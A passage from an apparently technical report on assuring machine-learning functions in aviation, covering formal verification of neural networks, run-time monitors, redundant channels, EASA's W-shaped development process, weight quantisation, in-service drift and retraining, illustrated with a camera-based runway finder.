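Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the ImageNet drop to how the new images were selected. Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets by how often human workers agreed with an image's label. Because they asked a limited number of workers about each image, some hard images got high scores by luck and entered the new set. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues were left with about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained.

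The correction makes the classifiers look better, but it strengthens the warning about test data. A careful team tried to reproduce a known data set and still ended up with harder images, and it took further research to find out why. A manufacturer has a harder task, because its test images have to match future landings, for which no data set exists yet.

### Comparing model error with acceptable risk

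Delseny and colleagues distinguish three cases, depending on how the uncertainty in the model compares with the risk that the system may pose.

| Model uncertainty | What engineers have to do |
| --- | --- |
| Well above the acceptable risk | Add protection that is independent of the model. Stricter development does not solve the problem. |
| About equal to the acceptable risk | Control both model errors and engineering faults, and keep their combined effect within the limit. |
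| Well below the acceptable risk | Concentrate on engineering faults, using the existing standards. |

Premise 6 applies only to the last row, where design errors made by people are the main concern. The collision-avoidance networks that engineers checked at every grid point come close to that case, at least for errors in reproducing the original tables.

On the available evidence, the runway finder belongs in the top row. Its true error rate might be low enough, but an authority can rely only on what the team can demonstrate. If every error counts, a test on 30,000 images with no errors still leaves a gap of more than seven orders of magnitude between the demonstrated rate and the required one. Filtering would close this gap only if errors were independent, which they are not. Developing the function at level B would reduce mistakes in its code and data handling, but not the much larger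 uncertainty about the network's errors.

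## What proof and run-time protection can add

Each test of the runway finder covers one image, and no feasible number of tests can show that it meets its required failure rate. Engineers have two main ways to address this. One is formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a network behaves as required for every input in some region, including untested ones. The other is to accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and add protection that catches its mistakes in flight.

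### A proof by hand

The two-neuron network that measures contrast is small enough to verify by hand. It adds max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two patches. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.3.

They can start with abstract interpretation, which computes with whole ranges of values at once. The ranges may come out too wide, but they never leave out a possible value. In the simplest version, each range is an interval:

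x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

neuron 1 lies between 0 and 0.2, and so does neuron 2

output = neuron 1 + neuron 2 lies between 0 and 0.4

The bound of 0.4 is valid but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation allows both neurons to output 0.2 at once. This is impossible, since each patch would have to be brighter than the other.

An exact solver removes this slack by considering cases separately. A neuron that computes max(0, z) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is linear in each case. If x₁ is at least x₂, neuron 2 outputs 0 and the contrast is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.2. If x₁ is smaller, neuron 1 outputs 0 and the contrast is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 0.2. These two cases cover every input, so the property holds for all inputs.

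For a larger network, the solver searches for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. Once it has fixed a case for every neuron, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can determine whether the resulting linear inequalities have a solution, which would be a counterexample. If no combination of cases yields one, the property holds. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

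*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, introduced a solver that avoids most of these splits. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver lets a neuron's input and output be inconsistent for a while, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a neuron only when it has to. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the method as sound and complete, meaning that it never declares a false property proven and that it reaches a definite answer given enough time.

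Newer tools also compute better bounds. If z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 0.2)/2. With d = x₁ − x₂, the two neurons of the contrast network therefore satisfy

neuron 1 + neuron 2 ≤ (d + 0.2)/2 + (−d + 0.2)/2 = 0.2

Because d cancels out, this proves the property without any splitting. The leading tools carry such linear bounds through the whole network and split neurons only where the resulting bounds are still too loose to prove the property.

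### Collision avoidance and component wear

Katz and colleagues tried their solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. One property to check might be that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), the solver could handle notably larger networks than earlier methods, but some properties took days to check and some runs never finished.

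Verification tools now solve the same problems routinely. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample is a specific encounter, so engineers can replay it and judge whether the network or the property is at fault.

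EASA and Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, examined these methods in a project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance) and published a report in April 2023. Collins also contributed a set of problems to the competition. The problems involve three networks that use recent sensor readings to estimate an aircraft component's remaining life, so that airlines can replace parts when needed instead of at fixed intervals.

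Collins specified three kinds of property. Robustness properties limit how much the estimate may change when 2 to 16 inputs vary by 5 to 40 per cent. Monotonicity properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift; for example, stronger signs of wear should not lengthen the estimated life. "If-then" properties require the estimate to stay within an expected range when the inputs are within given ranges. In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17.

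These properties look more like ordinary requirements than any available for the runway finder, because each input is a measurement with a meaning. But the robustness and monotonicity properties apply only around selected data points, so 45 proofs still leave most possible sensor readings uncovered.

### Shares solved in the 2026 competition

The best tool in the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. The table shows the best result any tool achieved on some of the tasks.

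| Task | Inputs | Parameters | Solved | Proofs among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Component life | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 | 45 |
| Objects in a room, moving camera | 5,376 | 0.5–7.4 million | 99 of 100 | 93 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 | 0 |
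| Large photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 |

The overall share is a poor guide to a new application, because proposers choose which problems to include. Nearly a third of the 3,373 problems came from one task with text classifiers of only about 4,000 parameters, while the proposers of the small-photograph task had removed the easy cases.

How hard a proof is depends on the size of the network, how large a region the proof must cover and how sensitive the network is within that region. The result for large photographs shows that size alone does not decide whether a proof is feasible, because that network has more than twice as many inputs as the runway finder. In the moving-camera task, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. An airliner on approach travels seven metres between two images, which is 700,000 times as far.

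Training can make proofs easier, but it can also reduce accuracy. One task uses classifiers trained for provable robustness on small photographs in ten classes. The standard version trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 in each pixel classifies 83.5 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, and a solver can prove the answer stable for 66.0 per cent. For changes of up to 8 levels, the figures fall to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. An airline would not want a runway finder that was right on only 57 per cent of clear images, however well its engineers understood it. Even for these networks, a solver with a limit of 1,000 seconds left about 5 per cent of the problems undecided.

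### Properties that solvers can express

A solver needs the property written as a formula over the network's inputs and outputs. The competition's new specification language allows formulas that compare two runs of the same network, so engineers can require the output to rise whenever a particular input rises. They cannot use such formulas to define a runway in an image, so for images they still mostly check how the network behaves under small pixel changes to known examples. These checks provide little evidence about its behavior in fog or at an unfamiliar airport.

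Researchers have found a partial workaround for this problem for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. They placed an image generator, itself a trained network, in front of the controller. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scenery. The properties therefore concern the aircraft's position instead of the pixels in an image. Nine tools solved all 60 problems for this network.

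The proofs cover every image that the generator can produce within the specified ranges. Engineers would need data to determine whether these images include, for example, a wet taxiway at dusk. The approach therefore moves the gap in data coverage from the controller to the model of its surroundings.

### Rounding errors and faulty solvers

Many solvers use exact real numbers to model a network's calculations, but an aircraft computer rounds after each operation. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, rounding can put one operation off by about 6 parts in 100 million. If a neuron adds 65,536 products, the worst-case error is about 0.4 per cent of the sum of their magnitudes. Actual errors are usually much smaller, but a proof with a margin smaller than the worst-case error does not strictly apply to the aircraft. The team can add a margin for rounding, or use whole-number arithmetic and verify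 that version of the network.

The competition's organisers had to change their rules because of this problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small numerical tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample to it, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules require an exact violation before a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof, but these rules still depend on one reference program, which also rounds numbers.

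The solver may have bugs too. Eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool gave 955 such answers, and its developer blames a last-minute bug for the invalid counterexamples. Another gave 94, and the winner gave one. The runner-up, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave none. That record is encouraging, but it is still only test evidence, which is what engineers would use the solver to avoid relying on.

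Verification tools may give wrong answers that go unnoticed. One tool claimed to have proved every property in a set of 200 image-classification problems, while the next best managed 123. The set's proposers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so false proofs were unlikely to be caught. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. A manufacturer could then focus its review on the checker, which can be much simpler than the tool that produced the proof.

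### Networks with a table of corrections

For functions with few inputs, engineers can also protect the system against errors they have found but not removed. Christensen and colleagues did this for the collision-avoidance networks described earlier by adding what they call a safety net, a small table that overrides a network wherever its advice is known to be wrong.

A less accurate network then needs a larger table, but the system is still correct at the grid points. The team also trained and tested each network on the same data. This is reasonable here because the data contain every grid point and the network only has to memorise them, though it would normally be a serious mistake.

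The finished systems take up 4.8 mebibytes (MiB) for turning advice and 223 MiB for climbing and descending advice. Both produce advice in a small fraction of a millisecond on a desktop processor, while the real system updates its advice once a second. Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with a table for the real system, which would need at least 4,096 MiB, far more than the 512 megabytes in a recent flight computer.

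That comparison makes the design look better than it is, because the two test systems are much smaller than the real one. A plain list of the best advice, with one byte for each grid point, would take about 2 MiB for turning and 35 MiB for climbing and descending, less than the safety nets. More compact storage would reduce the second safety net to an estimated 20 MiB. The experiment shows that the method gives correct results, but it has not yet been shown to save memory on the full system.

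The design works only if engineers already have a table that gives the right answer everywhere, and the grid has few enough points to check them all. They must also justify the rounding. The turning system rounds the bearing of the other aircraft to steps of 9 degrees, so the bearing can be off by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 5,000 feet, that error puts the aircraft's calculated position almost 400 feet to the side of its true one.

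An earlier design by Damour and colleagues (2021), which Christensen and colleagues describe, combined the corrections with formal proof. The team divided the situations into 304,000 boxes and used solvers to check whether the network's advice agreed with the table throughout each box. They added boxes without a proof to the correction table. The method also covers situations between grid points, but the team applied it only to a reduced problem with fixed aircraft speeds.

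### Monitors for the runway finder

The runway finder has no table of correct answers, so a monitor has to assess each output by indirect signs. The simplest monitor checks the input. It can switch the function off when the aircraft's height or the reported visibility is outside the ODD. It can also detect a frozen or overexposed camera image, but it can't detect a truck on the runway.

An out-of-distribution detector looks for images unlike those in the training data. In one common design, it takes the outputs z of a late layer in the network and computes

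distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ is the average of z over the training images and Σ describes how its components vary together. For a single neuron, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. If the neuron averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, an output of 13 is four standard deviations away, and the detector might raise an alarm.

However, the network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly, and it can make mistakes on one that seems familiar. The network that relies on terrain might respond to a river bend at a new airport much as it did to terrain in training, and report a runway in the wrong place. The detector receives the same internal signals, so it may also miss anything the network has learnt to ignore.

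A third monitor could check whether the change between successive outputs is physically possible, since a runway cannot jump sideways between two images. It would catch scattered errors but miss consistent ones, which are more dangerous.

When a monitor raises an alarm, something else has to take over. For an airliner, the fallback can be another landing aid or an order to abandon the approach and climb away. The fallback has to work in the conditions that caused the alarm, and it has to start soon enough. An aircraft flying at 70 metres a second travels 350 metres during a five-second delay. A driverless car can stop, but stopping on a motorway creates another hazard.

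### The monitor's miss rate

If the network produces misleading output at a rate of λ per hour and the monitor misses a share m of those cases, misleading output reaches the crew at a rate of λm per hour. Suppose the team has shown that λ is at most 10⁻³, which takes about 3,000 hours without a failure. The monitor can then miss no more than one failure in 10,000 if the combined rate is to meet the limit of 10⁻⁷.

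At 95 per cent confidence, the team would need about 30,000 independent network failures, all of which the monitor catches. If the network fails once in 1,000 hours, collecting them takes 30 million hours, exactly as long as testing the network without a monitor. The general formula shows why:

(3/m failures) × (1/λ hours per failure) = 3/(λm) hours

The team can save time by producing failures deliberately, for example with artificial fog or covered markings. It then has to show that the monitor catches real failures as reliably as artificial ones, including failures with causes nobody has thought of.

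A more sensitive monitor misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms. Suppose it wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good approaches. At three minutes per approach, there are 20 approaches in an hour of use, so a false alarm occurs every five hours on average. In the 1,000 hours between real failures, the crew gets 200 false alarms and may stop taking them seriously. If the engineers class a loss of the function as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per hour, the rate of false alarms alone is 200 times the limit.

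### Two channels with shared errors

Instead of a monitor, the team could install a second channel that finds the runway separately, and use the result only if the two agree. If each misleads with probability p in an hour, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the probability that both do so is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 3 × 10⁻⁴, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Both channels mislead, per hour | Compared with the limit of 10⁻⁷ |
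| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | Just within it |
| 0.001 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 times too high |
| 0.01 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 31 times too high |
| 0.1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 300 times too high |

The calculation is cautious because it assumes that two failures in the same hour happen at the same moment and produce matching errors. Even so, a correlation of 0.1 means that the second channel improves safety only about tenfold, however good each channel is. Two networks trained on the same labels or using similar cameras could easily share that many failures. Different training teams and network designs help, but they do not guarantee independent failures.

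Dissimilar redundancy goes further by using channels that work on different physical principles. The aircraft could compute the runway's position from satellite navigation and a surveyed map, then compare it with the camera's result. Fog and worn paint affect only the camera, and radio interference affects only the satellite navigation. The team still has to look for errors that the channels share. If the map's survey is faulty and the team also used it to label the training images, both channels will put the runway in the same wrong place.

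### Verifying the protection

How well engineers can verify a monitor depends mainly on how it works. A range check on height, or a comparison between two positions, is a short conventional program. Its requirements fit on a page, reviewers can read the code, and testers can divide the inputs into real equivalence classes. The established methods therefore apply to it as they do to the landing-gear horn.

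A learnt out-of-distribution detector needs the same kind of evidence as the network it protects, and some of that evidence is harder to obtain. The detector must recognise conditions missing from the data, but a test set can include only the missing conditions that somebody thought of. A detector that flags every image of snow or volcanic ash may still accept an image of a new type of runway light. Such a detector can reduce errors or show the team where to collect more data, but it gives little support to a claim about rare failures.

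The satellite comparison makes the evidence manageable. If the network gives misleading output at most once in 1,000 hours, and the comparison fails to catch this at most once in 10,000 cases, the combined rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. The team can support the first figure by testing about 60,000 approaches. It can support the second with failure rates for the satellite equipment, conventional assurance for the comparison program and a physical argument that the two channels fail independently. The case depends heavily on this last argument, since tests cannot confirm independence at such low rates.

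The comparison can also miss errors below a certain size. If the satellite position is accurate to 10 metres and the alarm sounds at a difference of 30 metres, the camera's result can be 40 metres off without an alarm. An error that size may be acceptable several kilometres from the runway, but a runway is often only 45 metres wide. Safety assessors might therefore allow the function early in the approach and forbid it near touchdown.

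### Functions that proof or independent checks can support

Proof restores the most confidence for control and advisory functions that take only a few measurements as inputs and for which engineers can state what the output must be. For ACAS Xu, solvers can prove or disprove selected properties in minutes, and a correction table can make the output match a known solution at every point on a grid. Doubts remain about the original table, the rounding and the accuracy of the sensors, but these are familiar subjects for aerospace engineers.

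For perception, proofs about small pixel changes contribute little to the safety argument. Confidence has to come mainly from a check that does not share the network's weaknesses, and the camera can then serve as an aid whose errors the rest of the system can tolerate. This works for the runway finder because runways don't move, so its output can be compared with their surveyed positions. A map can't show which vehicles are on the runway, so a network that detects them has to be checked against radar or another independent sensor. Without one, the aircraft cannot tell when the network has missed a vehicle.

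## How the problems affect verification and validation at each level

Engineers have to plan an independent check on the runway finder long before anyone trains the network, because the check determines how accurate the network needs to be. Tests measure the network's actual accuracy much later, and the results can force engineers to change the plan. It therefore matters when in development a doubt arises and whether engineers can resolve it at another stage.

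### EASA's W-shaped process

Developers build a conventional program once, at the bottom of the V, but they build a learnt function twice. They first train a model, usually on powerful computers on the ground, and then turn it into software or hardware for the aircraft. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA therefore extends the V into a W with two low points:

1. Requirements: the team writes and validates the requirements for the ML constituent, including its ODD and the quality of data it needs.
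2. Data management: the team collects, labels and prepares the data and divides them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Learning process management: it chooses the family of models, the loss and the way of setting the initial weights, and fixes acceptable levels of error.
4. Training: at the first low point, the optimisation procedure sets the weights, and the team compares versions on the validation data.
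5. Learning process verification: at the middle peak, the team measures the trained model on the test data.
6. Implementation: at the second low point, the team converts the model for the aircraft's computer.
7. Verification and integration of the implemented model: the team repeats the main tests on the converted model and connects it to the rest of the system.
8. Verification of the verification: the team confirms that its tests covered the requirements and the ODD, and that its data sets were suitable.
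9. Verification of the constituent's requirements in the complete system.

Established methods cover the validation in step 1 and all of step 9. The parts of the system without machine learning follow an ordinary V-shaped process in parallel. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03 for comment. It extends the guidance to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by interacting with its surroundings.

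If the trained model falls short in step 5, the team goes back to the data or the learning choices. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test data and require a new, independent test set. With 10,000 images per test and five rounds of training, the team could need 50,000 test images. By contrast, testers of the landing-gear horn can reuse their tests after every correction, because 499, 500 and 501 feet remain the right heights to check.

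### Proof and testing on a single V

Delseny and colleagues keep the ordinary V-model and consider where proofs and tests belong in it. They distinguish properties that the design guarantees from properties that engineers prove after training. For example, if a network of the units described earlier is designed so that every weight, apart from the biases, is zero or positive, no output can fall when an input rises. This holds whatever values training produces within that constraint, so engineers don't need a solver to prove it.

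| Stage of the V | Proof | Testing and monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational concept | Choose the essential properties and ask whether the design could guarantee them | Describe the surroundings for simulated scenarios |
| Requirements and architecture | Build the guaranteed properties into the design | Specify monitors and comparisons between computers |
| Detailed design | Prove further properties of the trained model | Select monitoring techniques |
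| Implementation | | Test small pieces of code and the effects of rounding |
| Integration | Check all states the system can reach | Compare results on different computers |
| Validation | | Test robustness, examine what the model relies on, collect experience from users |

According to the white paper, this is a first proposal, and placing proofs about the trained model under detailed design may look artificial. A team could use the table to plan its proofs, but the V has no separate stage for data. The W includes that stage and shows the return to it after a failed test. Both schemes require a separate check of the model on the aircraft's computer.

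### The operational concept and the hazards

At the top of the V, validation means asking pilots, operators and safety specialists whether the description of the function and its hazards is right. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) divides the description into the current system, the reasons for changing it, the proposed system, the division of tasks between people and machine, and a set of scenarios. Some scenarios must take the system outside its intended conditions. For the runway finder, one such scenario might describe an approach in which fog closes in at 400 feet and specify who decides to climb away.

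The learnt function hardly changes the list of hazards, since the output can still only be missing or misleading. But engineers can't use the design to rule out particular mistakes, so they should assume that the network may report any position in the image, including a wrong one that looks plausible. They can use simulator trials to measure how often crews notice such an error, but the scenarios may not include every condition that matters.

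### System requirements and architecture

The team must next check that the requirements for the system's parts together satisfy the safety objective. In the design with a satellite comparison, the network is allowed to give misleading output once in 1,000 hours, and the comparison is allowed to miss one such case in 10,000. The team has to set the network's rate before anyone knows whether training can achieve it.

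EASA asks developers to feed the measured performance back into the safety assessment. If tests can only support a rate of one misleading output in 300 hours, the comparison must miss no more than 3 in 100,000 of those outputs. If the team can't support that figure either, it has to add another check or limit the use of the function.

The architecture also affects whether the team can use the planned industry standard. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of their draft, the standard's process does not apply above level C. The runway finder's function is level B, so the process would apply to its network only if the independent comparison justified giving the network a lower level.

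### Requirements for the ML constituent

The draft standard treats the model and the data processing it needs as a single unit for assurance. Engineers use conventional methods down to the level of this unit and then switch to the learning process. The unit's operational design domain (ODD) must describe conditions in more detail than the operational domain, EASA's term for the conditions in which the whole system operates. A pilot cares about visibility in metres, but the network also depends on the camera's contrast and on blur from vibration.

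Experts validate these parameters by checking their ranges and how they depend on each other. They can't derive the full list from a written requirement, so the data stage starts with a list that may be missing some conditions. Some choices about data and training also create derived requirements, which the team has to send back up to a higher level for a safety review.

The team may restrict the ODD to those of the system's operating conditions in which the model performs well enough. This is legitimate if the crew or the aircraft can recognise the excluded conditions. Suppose the runway finder is unreliable when visibility is below 1,500 metres. The crew can check the airport's weather report, although the fog may thicken after the report. If the runway finder is unreliable on runways with worn markings, no instrument on the aircraft measures the wear, so the manufacturer would have to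 limit the function to a list of inspected runways.

### The data

An ordinary V has no equivalent of this level, because programmers don't derive code from data. EASA asks developers to check the data after every processing step and to be able to reproduce each step from the original source. Steps that look harmless can cause errors. For example, one of the listed options for a missing value is to replace it with the average. If a program did this to an aircraft's distance from the runway during a three-minute approach at 70 metres a second, a missing value at the threshold, where the distance should be zero, would become 6.3 kilometres.

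The agency also wants a second check of the data and the ODD once the implemented model has passed its tests. By then the team may have narrowed the ODD or added images, so its early assessment of coverage may no longer apply. Even with both checks, the model can still learn from label errors that also affect the test set and from cues that nobody noticed.

### The trained model

Reviewers of conventional code would now compare it with the low-level requirements. For a trained model, EASA asks for tests against the requirements and for three further kinds of evidence:

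- The learning algorithm is stable if small changes to the training images, labels or initial weights do not greatly change the result.
- The trained model is stable if sensor noise and similar variations within the ODD do not greatly change its output.
- The trained model is robust if it copes with adverse conditions, which include fog, out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial examples.

Stability tests do not replace a measurement of accuracy, because a network that always reports a runway in the centre of the image is stable even when the runway is elsewhere. The agency therefore also requires numerical bounds on generalisation, which developers can base on a large test set. They pass a residual error rate to the next level, but the test data support that rate only for conditions similar to those in the test set.

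### From the trained model to the aircraft's computer

Before the frozen model can run in the aircraft, developers remove the parts used only in training, convert the file to another format, adapt the calculations to a smaller computer and compile the program. They also have to reproduce the pre-processing. If the training script divided every pixel by 255 and the aircraft's program doesn't, the weighted sums in the first layer will be 255 times too large, even though every weight is correct.

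Storing weights at reduced precision changes their values. Suppose a layer's largest weight is 1, and developers store all its weights as whole numbers from −127 to 127. Each step is then 1/127, or about 0.0079. A weight of 0.012 becomes 0.0157, and a weight of 0.003 becomes zero. If the largest weight had been 0.05, the steps would have been 20 times finer, so a single unusually large weight can make all the others less accurate. Developers can reduce this effect by using a separate step size for each unit.

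Rounding also affects the sums, and as in training, the order of the additions matters. A 16-bit floating-point number keeps 11 binary digits, or a little over three decimal digits. Suppose a unit adds 65,536 products of 0.1 each, for a correct total of 6,553.6. If the computer adds them one at a time in 16-bit arithmetic, the total stops at 256, because the next number the format can represent is 256.25 and adding 0.1 rounds back to 256. If the computer adds the products in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, it gets 6,552. Using a 32-bit number for the running total avoids the problem.

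Developers may also rearrange the arithmetic to save time. Applying a filter with weights g₀, g₁ and g₂ to four neighbouring pixels d₀ to d₃ gives two outputs and normally takes six multiplications. Winograd's method, which EASA lists among the permitted optimisations, needs four:

m₁ = (d₀ − d₂)g₀

m₂ = (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2

m₃ = (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2

m₄ = (d₁ − d₃)g₂

The outputs are m₁ + m₂ + m₃ and m₂ − m₃ − m₄. With pixels 10, 20, 30 and 40 and weights 1, 0 and 0, both methods give 10 and 20. But Winograd's method uses a combined weight of 0.5. If the program stored combined weights as whole numbers and rounded 0.5 up to 1, both outputs would be 40. The shortcut is mathematically exact, but its combined weights need more precision than the original weights.

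### Showing that the two models are equivalent

Testers have an advantage at this stage because the trained model supplies the expected output, so they can compare the two models on unlabelled flight recordings. If the models never differ by more than the permitted amount on a million independent images, the rate of larger differences is below about 3 in a million at 95 per cent confidence.

The permitted difference has to follow from the system's requirements. If the runway finder's camera covers 40 degrees with 256 pixels, one pixel corresponds to about 14 metres at a distance of 5 kilometres and 1.4 metres at 500 metres. At 5 kilometres, a difference of two pixels, or about 27 metres, would use up most of the 30-metre limit in the satellite comparison, leaving little room for the network's own error.

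Small numerical differences can also change a decision. Suppose the network reports a runway if its internal score exceeds 0.5, and the two models' scores never differ by more than 0.001. If 20 of 10,000 images score within 0.001 of 0.5, the models may disagree about whether those 20 contain a runway. Testers should therefore compare the final outputs image by image, because overall accuracy can stay the same if new errors offset corrected ones.

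Ordinary images may not reveal the worst differences between a network and a version of it with rounded weights. Delseny and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly alters test images, keeps those that put the network in new states, and looks for problems such as inconsistent behaviour between the two versions. The search can find faults, but finding none doesn't prove that the versions are equivalent.

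Proofs about the trained model may not hold after conversion either. For example, suppose a unit adds three inputs, each multiplied by 0.33. If no input changes by more than some amount, the output changes by at most 0.99 times that amount. If developers round the weights to the nearest eighth, each becomes 0.375, and the factor rises to 1.125. The output can now change by more than the largest change in an input, which a proof about the trained unit would have ruled out. Engineers therefore need to verify the rounded version.

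Delseny and colleagues mention that rounding a model's weights during conversion can improve generalisation. But if conversion changes the model's behaviour, the earlier test results describe a different function. EASA therefore moves such changes back into the learning process, so that the tests of the trained model cover them. It lets developers skip the analysis of differences between computers if they verify all the model's properties on the target hardware. Existing guidance for that hardware covers several types of chip but not the special features of graphics processors, such as unpredictable timing.

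Conventional engineering handles the conversion of the trained model into the deployed one better than the other problems at this level, because the trained model is a precise reference and engineers can run an almost unlimited number of tests against it. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect. This makes sense if "correct" means that the model meets its agreed error limits, because even a perfect copy repeats the trained model's mistakes, such as relying on terrain.

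### The integrated system

Integration tests check whether the parts work together. For a learnt function, EASA expects tests of the constituent on the target computer and then with its real sensors and neighbouring systems. The second set can reveal problems that tests on stored images miss. For example, if the camera takes 60 milliseconds to deliver an image and the network needs 80 to process it, an aircraft flying at 70 metres a second has moved almost 10 metres by the time the result appears.

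Conventional methods work well for timing, connections and the logic that switches to a fallback. They also let the team test the satellite comparison with deliberately wrong positions. But flight tests include few rare conditions, so the residual error rate, the gaps in the ODD and any error shared by the camera and the comparison can all remain when the system enters service.

### Drift in service

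The conditions in which a model operates can change after the model is frozen. Suppose the runway finder is wrong on 0.5 per cent of images by day and 2 per cent at night. If an airline raises the share of its landings made at night from 20 to 40 per cent, the overall error rate rises from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent. Engineers call this change in inputs data drift. In concept drift, the correct answer for the same input changes. If an airport turns a runway into a taxiway, the same strip of concrete may now require the output "none".

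*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study based on standards, literature and expert interviews, recommends continuously comparing a system's inputs and outputs in service with those from training. EASA expects systems to record data for this comparison. The study finds that practical guidance for the in-service phase is still vague or depends on developers and operators.

Serious errors should be too rare for a monitoring programme to detect drift by counting them, so a team would have to count a more common warning sign, such as disagreement between the camera and the satellite position. Suppose the two normally disagree in one approach in 1,000, and drift doubles that rate. In 20,000 approaches, the team would expect 20 disagreements without drift and 40 with it. An alarm set at 32 disagreements would go off less than 1 per cent of the time without drift and about 90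 per cent of the time with it.

A fleet that makes 500 approaches a day would collect this evidence in 40 days. If the change affected only one airport with five approaches a day, collecting it would take 11 years. Monitoring therefore works much better for changes across the fleet, or for local changes that cause many errors, than for a slight deterioration at a single airport. For small local changes, the team needs notices from airports about new lights, markings and building work.

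### Retraining and regressions

Retraining the network to correct a weakness may cause regressions, which are failures on cases that it handled correctly before. Retraining can cause regressions even when the team corrects nothing. In the fixed-seed runs by Pham and colleagues, replacing the version that recognised the most camels with the one that recognised the fewest would have caused regressions on at least 11 images, assuming that the test contained 21 camels.

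An improved total can hide regressions. Suppose the old runway finder was wrong on 100 of 10,000 test images and the new one is wrong on 90. The new version may have corrected 10 images and broken none, or corrected all 100 and broken 90 others. The team has to compare the versions image by image. If it finds 30 repaired images and 20 broken ones, a standard test for paired results, McNemar's test, gives

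χ² = (30 − 20)² / (30 + 20) = 2

This is below the usual limit of 3.84, so the improvement could be due to chance, even if the images are independent. The broken images may also matter more than the total. If 15 of the 20 show the same airport at dusk, the new version could be dangerous there even though it is better on average.

A team can keep a permanent set of difficult images that every new version must handle. These images work well for catching known faults that return. But developers also use them to guide training, so the team needs fresh test data too, and collecting it takes up much of the time between versions.

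### What a new version costs

When a programmer changes the horn's threshold from 500 to 600 feet, the team can use traceability to find which tests the change affects. After retraining, the team can't assume that any requirement is unaffected. It has to repeat the tests of the trained model, the conversion and the integrated system, even if it added only a few hundred training images.

The time testing takes depends mainly on the data. The 60,000 or so approaches that support the network's rate in the satellite design contain 108 million images, which a computer that processes 1,000 images a second can test in 30 hours. If developers have already studied the failures in these recordings, however, the team needs new recordings. Collecting them at 500 approaches a day takes 120 days, so a team that retrained every three months could not collect a complete new test set for each version.

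A manufacturer can save effort by keeping the data tools, the conversion process and the comparison program unchanged and reusing the evidence for them. It might also accept a smaller fresh test if the old and new versions agree on almost every stored approach. But it would have to justify how much of the old evidence still applies, because the versions' agreement on stored images is weak evidence that they will agree in new conditions.

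When an applicant reuses an existing model in another aircraft, EASA asks for an assessment of whether the intended behaviour, the operational design domain (ODD) and the required performance still match. If a bought-in model has functions the applicant doesn't need, the applicant should deactivate them. Engineers can disconnect an unused output, but the weights that produce it may also contribute to the outputs they keep.

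### Offsetting a doubt at another level

The half-second lag in the labels shows how the levels depend on each other. The trained model passes its tests despite the lag, and so does the exact copy on the aircraft's computer. But during integration, the team compares the camera's result with a correctly timed satellite position. Close to the runway, where the camera can resolve such distances, the two differ by 35 metres. This exceeds the comparison's 30-metre limit and raises an alarm on one approach after another, and the team can trace the fault back to the labels.

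With a lag of 0.3 seconds, the difference would be 21 metres, and no alarm would sound. Engineers could still find the fault by averaging the recorded differences over many approaches, because random errors would average out to about zero and the error caused by the lag would not.

Suppose the satellite equipment delivers its position half a second late, during data collection and in service. The camera, the satellite position, the labels, the test results and the service records would then all agree. More training, more test flights of the same kind and a more accurate conversion would not remove the error. The team could find it with a ground radar that measures the aircraft's position independently, but only if someone had thought to question the satellite equipment's clock.

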